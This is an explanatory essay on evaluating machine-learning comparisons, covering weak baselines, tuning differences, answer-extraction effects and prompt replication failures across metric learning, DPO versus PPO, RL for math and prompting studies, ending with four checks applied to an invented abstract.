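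Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together. Papers in this field had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) concluded that the real improvements were "marginal at best". When they used the same network for every method and tuned each one without looking at the test set, most methods performed about equally well.

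They also found where some of the claimed gains came from. One widely cited paper had used a newer network than its rivals. Before any metric learning, that network scored 43.5 percent on a car recognition test and the rivals' network scored 33.9, so the new method started almost 10 points ahead. Another paper's code included a setting worth 2 points that the paper never mentioned. Most papers had also chosen their settings by checking results on the test set during training. A reader could have noticed the newer network from the papers, but would have needed the code to find the unmentioned setting.

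### DPO against PPO

A later dispute concerned two methods for aligning language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, had done well on academic tests. Companies with successful chatbots had used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that usually first trains a separate model to score answers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academic comparisons had used PPO with poor settings.

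They tested this on programming problems, using a model with 34 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of five attempts. Each of the last three rows adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| DPO, repeated on new answers | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
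| PPO, basic settings | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Rescaled learning signal | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Slowly updated reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On introductory problems, DPO scored 16 points higher than basic PPO but 10 points lower than well-tuned PPO. The table shows that basic PPO scored less than half as much as the model it started from, which is a warning sign. When training makes a model that much worse, the settings are a likely cause.

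DPO deserves the same suspicion. On a harder set of programming problems, the starting model solved 15.2 percent, PPO raised that to 22.4, and DPO lowered it to zero, producing meaningless code. Xu and colleagues blame DPO's training objective, which compares only the two answers in each pair. They prove that it can therefore raise the probability of answers that appear in no pair. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out bad settings, and a score of zero is weak evidence of how DPO performs when it is set up well.

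In the safety test by Xu and colleagues, DPO at first gave safe answers 55.4 percent of the time, against 99.5 percent for PPO. Extra fine-tuning on safe answers raised DPO to 71.8 percent, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8 percent. Repeating DPO on newly generated answers raised it to 99.9 percent. These changes closed the 44-point gap in safety, but PPO's answers remained more helpful.

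This also makes the claim in the paper's abstract that PPO can surpass other methods "in all cases" slightly too strong. With Llama 1, the repeated version of DPO gave safe answers 100 percent of the time and PPO 98.6 percent, so PPO does better there only if helpfulness counts too.

In a newer comparison, the best method depended on the criterion. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used PPO, DPO and two related methods, ORPO and KTO, to train copies of the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers, and PPO and DPO were the safest. PPO best balanced keeping answers short with offering constructive alternatives when refusing a request. A paper that reported only one of these criteria could make PPO, DPO or KTO look best. The base model was old, so the exact order may not hold for current models.

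### A dispute over starting scores

In 2025, several papers reported surprising results about reinforcement learning for math. Normally, a program checks the model's answers during training and rewards the correct ones. *Spurious Rewards*, one of these papers, reported that random rewards also worked, raising the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points.

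Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers in an essay that May, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. They compared the starting score each paper reported with scores from the model's developers or from standardised tests, and found that most were too low. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had scored about 64 percent on a standardised test. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly. Chandak and colleagues argued that better prompts, answer formats and sampling settings could have produced much of the gain without training.

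They didn't rerun any experiments. They conceded that some of their comparisons weren't fully fair, because the developers' scores came from prompts with demonstrations and the trained models were sometimes given none. They argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

#### The objection in the comments

A reader of the essay raised two objections. The first was that 49 percent seemed believable, since Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4 percent for this model. The authors replied that the 55.4 percent was for the full MATH collection, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other papers had found about 64 percent on the subset.

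The second, more serious objection was that the better test set-up might add the same 15 points to every model, including the trained ones, in which case the gains from training would be as large as reported. Running the trained and untrained versions of each model in the same set-up would test this. The authors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They asked researchers to publish every individual answer in future. They also said their main point was the narrower one that if changing the test settings can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether training has improved reasoning.

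The reader first took the essay to claim that the papers were probably wrong, then suggested the weaker conclusion that they gave too little evidence for confidence in their results. The essay's evidence supports the weaker conclusion, because showing that a starting score is too low makes the size of a gain uncertain but doesn't show that the gain is zero.

The distinction is easy to lose in retelling. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the essay as an attempted replication in which the replicators failed to see improvements, although no replication took place.

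#### Testing both versions in one set-up

The 64 percent figure came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which had already reported the kind of test the reader wanted, on models that their developers had released. The table gives its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three versions trained by reinforcement learning, and the developers' own instruction-tuned version. AIME has 30 questions a year.

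| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

On MATH-500, reinforcement learning added 12 to 15 points when both versions of the model were evaluated on the same test. This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning improved this model's scores, and it contradicts the strongest reading of the essay.

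The table also helps answer the objection about a flat 15 points. *Spurious Rewards* reported a final score of about 78 percent with correct rewards, which is close to the 76.5 to 79.4 percent in the table. If its test had understated the trained model's score by 15 points too, the true score would be about 93, well above even the instruction-tuned version. The test therefore probably understated the untrained model's score much more than the trained model's, and the real gain was probably nearer 14 points than 28.8. By the same reasoning, random rewards would have added about 6 points instead of 21. These are rough estimates, because nobody ran those trained models in the common set-up.

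Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement in Open-RS, a set of models trained from a version of DeepSeek-R1, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on three tests. On exams of 30 or 40 questions, one extra correct answer adds about 3 points, and scores varied widely between runs of the same model. LIMR's 10-point gain on the 2024 AIME did not appear on the 2025 exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. But the 2025 exam was also harder, and it may have had too few questions that any of these models could answer for a real gain to show.

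*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the surprising results in reinforcement learning, including learning from a single example or from inaccurate rewards, appeared only when the model could already do the task well. Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on harder tasks. The surprising results may therefore be real changes in score that involve little new ability.

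#### How much of a gain is answer format?

Chandak and colleagues listed answer format among the likely causes of the low starting scores. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured format's effect on another kind of claim, that training on mathematics also improves answers to general multiple-choice questions.

Some answer extractors, the programs that find a model's answer in its text, look only inside the command that draws a box around the answer. Lyu generated answers once from models before and after training, then scored them twice, first with extractors from public code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. If the gain is *g* with the public extractor and *f* with the more flexible one, the share of *g* that comes from format is (*g* − *f*)/*g*.

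With the flexible extractor, one model's gain on a set of science questions fell from 30.6 points to 9.8, so format accounted for 68 percent of the original gain. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, and format accounted for 82 percent overall. Training had mostly taught the models to put their answers in the box. When other language models read a sample of the answers in place of the flexible extractor, format's share was 77 percent.

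The choice of extractor could turn a gain into a loss. The same answers to the science questions showed a gain of 30.6 points with two public extractors, a gain of 1.0 with a third, and a loss of 1.8 with a fourth.

The finding has limits. In free-form mathematics, both versions already boxed almost every answer, so format explained almost none of the gain for extractors that read only the box. It also explained only 2.1 percent of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair that used a different training recipe. Before that test, Lyu had declared that a share below 40 percent would limit the conclusion to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests their developers had not used them on. The 82 percent therefore doesn't estimate how much of any published gain came from format, but it does show that readers should ask which extractor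 produced a score.

### Do well-known prompting techniques replicate?

The disputes so far are about training, but Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025) retested claims about prompts in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, for six effects reported in earlier papers and found almost no statistically significant differences.

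An earlier version of the study, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), gives detailed results for five of the effects on six models. The researchers picked 150 error-free questions from each of five reasoning tests.

| Addition to the prompt | Original claim | Result on retesting |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy rises by 36 percent on average | No average change |
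| The model should answer as an expert | Better answers | 1 percent gain, not significant |
| An emotional appeal | Relative improvement of 115 percent | 1 percent gain, not significant |
| The question, repeated | Gains of 2.5 to 2.9 percent | Significant only for the two Llama 3 models |
| A biography of an uneducated user | Worse answers than for an educated user | No significant difference |

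Repeating the question came closest to replicating, but the original paper reported that it also helped GPT-3.5, and here it didn't. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repetition made little difference when models were asked to think step by step, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties in 28 tests. Because the study used a lenient threshold, one or two of those wins could easily be luck.

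The emotional appeals are the clearest case of selective reporting. The original study's headline figure was based on the best of the 11 appeals tested. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the study's results over all 11, the relative improvement was 2.6 percent. A reader could have calculated this from the original paper without running any model.

Step-by-step prompting is a harder case. By 2024, many models reasoned before answering without being told to, so the baseline already included much of what the technique used to add. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, but its accuracy was practically the same. This can't fully explain the new result, since GPT-3.5 often answered without reasoning and still didn't benefit significantly. But the new result doesn't show that the original one was wrong for the models of 2022. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested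 eight techniques and found that the ones that helped all led the model to reason before answering, while their particular wording added little.

The retest also depended on the researchers' choices. Vaugrante and colleagues selected the questions by hand, and they expected the techniques to fail. With 150 questions per test, even a gain of 8.7 points for one model was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence about any particular model and task. The averages over all models and questions are much more precise, and they are good evidence against large general gains.

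### Four checks on one abstract

These disputes suggest four questions to ask of any finished comparison:

1. Does the baseline score as well as it does in other papers, and at least as well as the untouched model?
2. Does the paper print the full prompts for both conditions?
3. How many versions did the team try for each condition?
4. Does the gap survive a different way of extracting the answers?

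Here is an invented abstract to try them on:

> We introduce Second Look, in which a model drafts advice, criticises the draft for flattery and rewrites it. On 200 questions from a public sycophancy benchmark, an open 8-billion-parameter model gives honest advice 88 percent of the time with Second Look, against 71 percent with a standard instruction. We grade the verdict on the last line of each answer. After careful refinement, one set of prompts works for every topic, and we print it in the appendix.

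The gap is 17 points, which is too large to be luck with 200 questions.

For the first check, the reader looks up the benchmark's own paper. If it reports 80 percent for the same model with a plain instruction, the new paper's baseline is 9 points too low, and something in the set-up probably lowered it. Under-reported baselines are common outside language model research too. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review by McGreivy and Hakim, which covered 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard methods and found that 60 of them had under-reported the standard methods' performance.

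The abstract fails the second check unless the appendix also contains the "standard instruction". The exact text matters because a single missing requirement can account for most of a gap, as it did for Self-Refine. If the paper omits the baseline's prompt, the reader can look for it in the code.

"Careful refinement" means that the team tried several versions of Second Look's prompts, but the abstract gives no number and mentions no refinement of the baseline. If the prompt spread is 4 points, trying 20 prompts for Second Look and only one for the baseline could account for about 9 points, roughly half of the reported gap.

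The fourth check concerns the phrase "on the last line". Second Look's rewriting step may lead the model to end with a verdict, while baseline answers often give the verdict first and then explain it. Suppose the team has published all its answers, and the reader regrades them, accepting a verdict anywhere. The baseline rises from 71 to 79 percent and Second Look from 88 to 89, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 10.

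Subtracting the 9 points found in the first check as well would be a mistake. The baseline now scores 79, almost the published 80, so the strict grading probably made it look weak. Several failed checks can have the same cause, and adding up their effects would then make the method look worse than it is.

### What a failed check proves

The remaining 10 points could come mostly from the extra prompt work or entirely from the method, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which. A reader can fairly say that Second Look, with these prompts, beat this instruction by about 10 points on these questions. The claim that criticising a draft reduces sycophancy still has to be tested against an instruction that received as much work as Second Look's prompts.

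A failed check is a reason to lower confidence in the size of a gain, but seldom a reason to believe the opposite claim. In the common set-up, the gains from reinforcement learning held up for three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and vanished for Open-RS. Readers could not have predicted this difference from a general suspicion of weak baselines. If a paper doesn't report the number of attempts, that is even weaker evidence, because a team that wrote one prompt per condition may not have thought to mention it.

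Passing all four checks doesn't prove that a comparison was fair either. The same published prompt can affect the two conditions differently, as the judge prompt did in the debate study.

Critics' work needs checking too, because someone who sets out to show that a method fails can choose the questions, models and reference score, and can run the method with poor settings. Xu and colleagues defended PPO against comparisons that used poor setups for it, and then reported a DPO model that scored zero.

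When a check fails, the easiest next step is to ask the authors for the individual answers, which anyone can regrade on a laptop without running a model. If the gap remains after regrading, the next step is to improve the baseline's prompt and rerun the baseline on the same questions. For a trained model, someone also has to run the versions from before and after training in the same set-up, which is possible only if the authors release the trained version.
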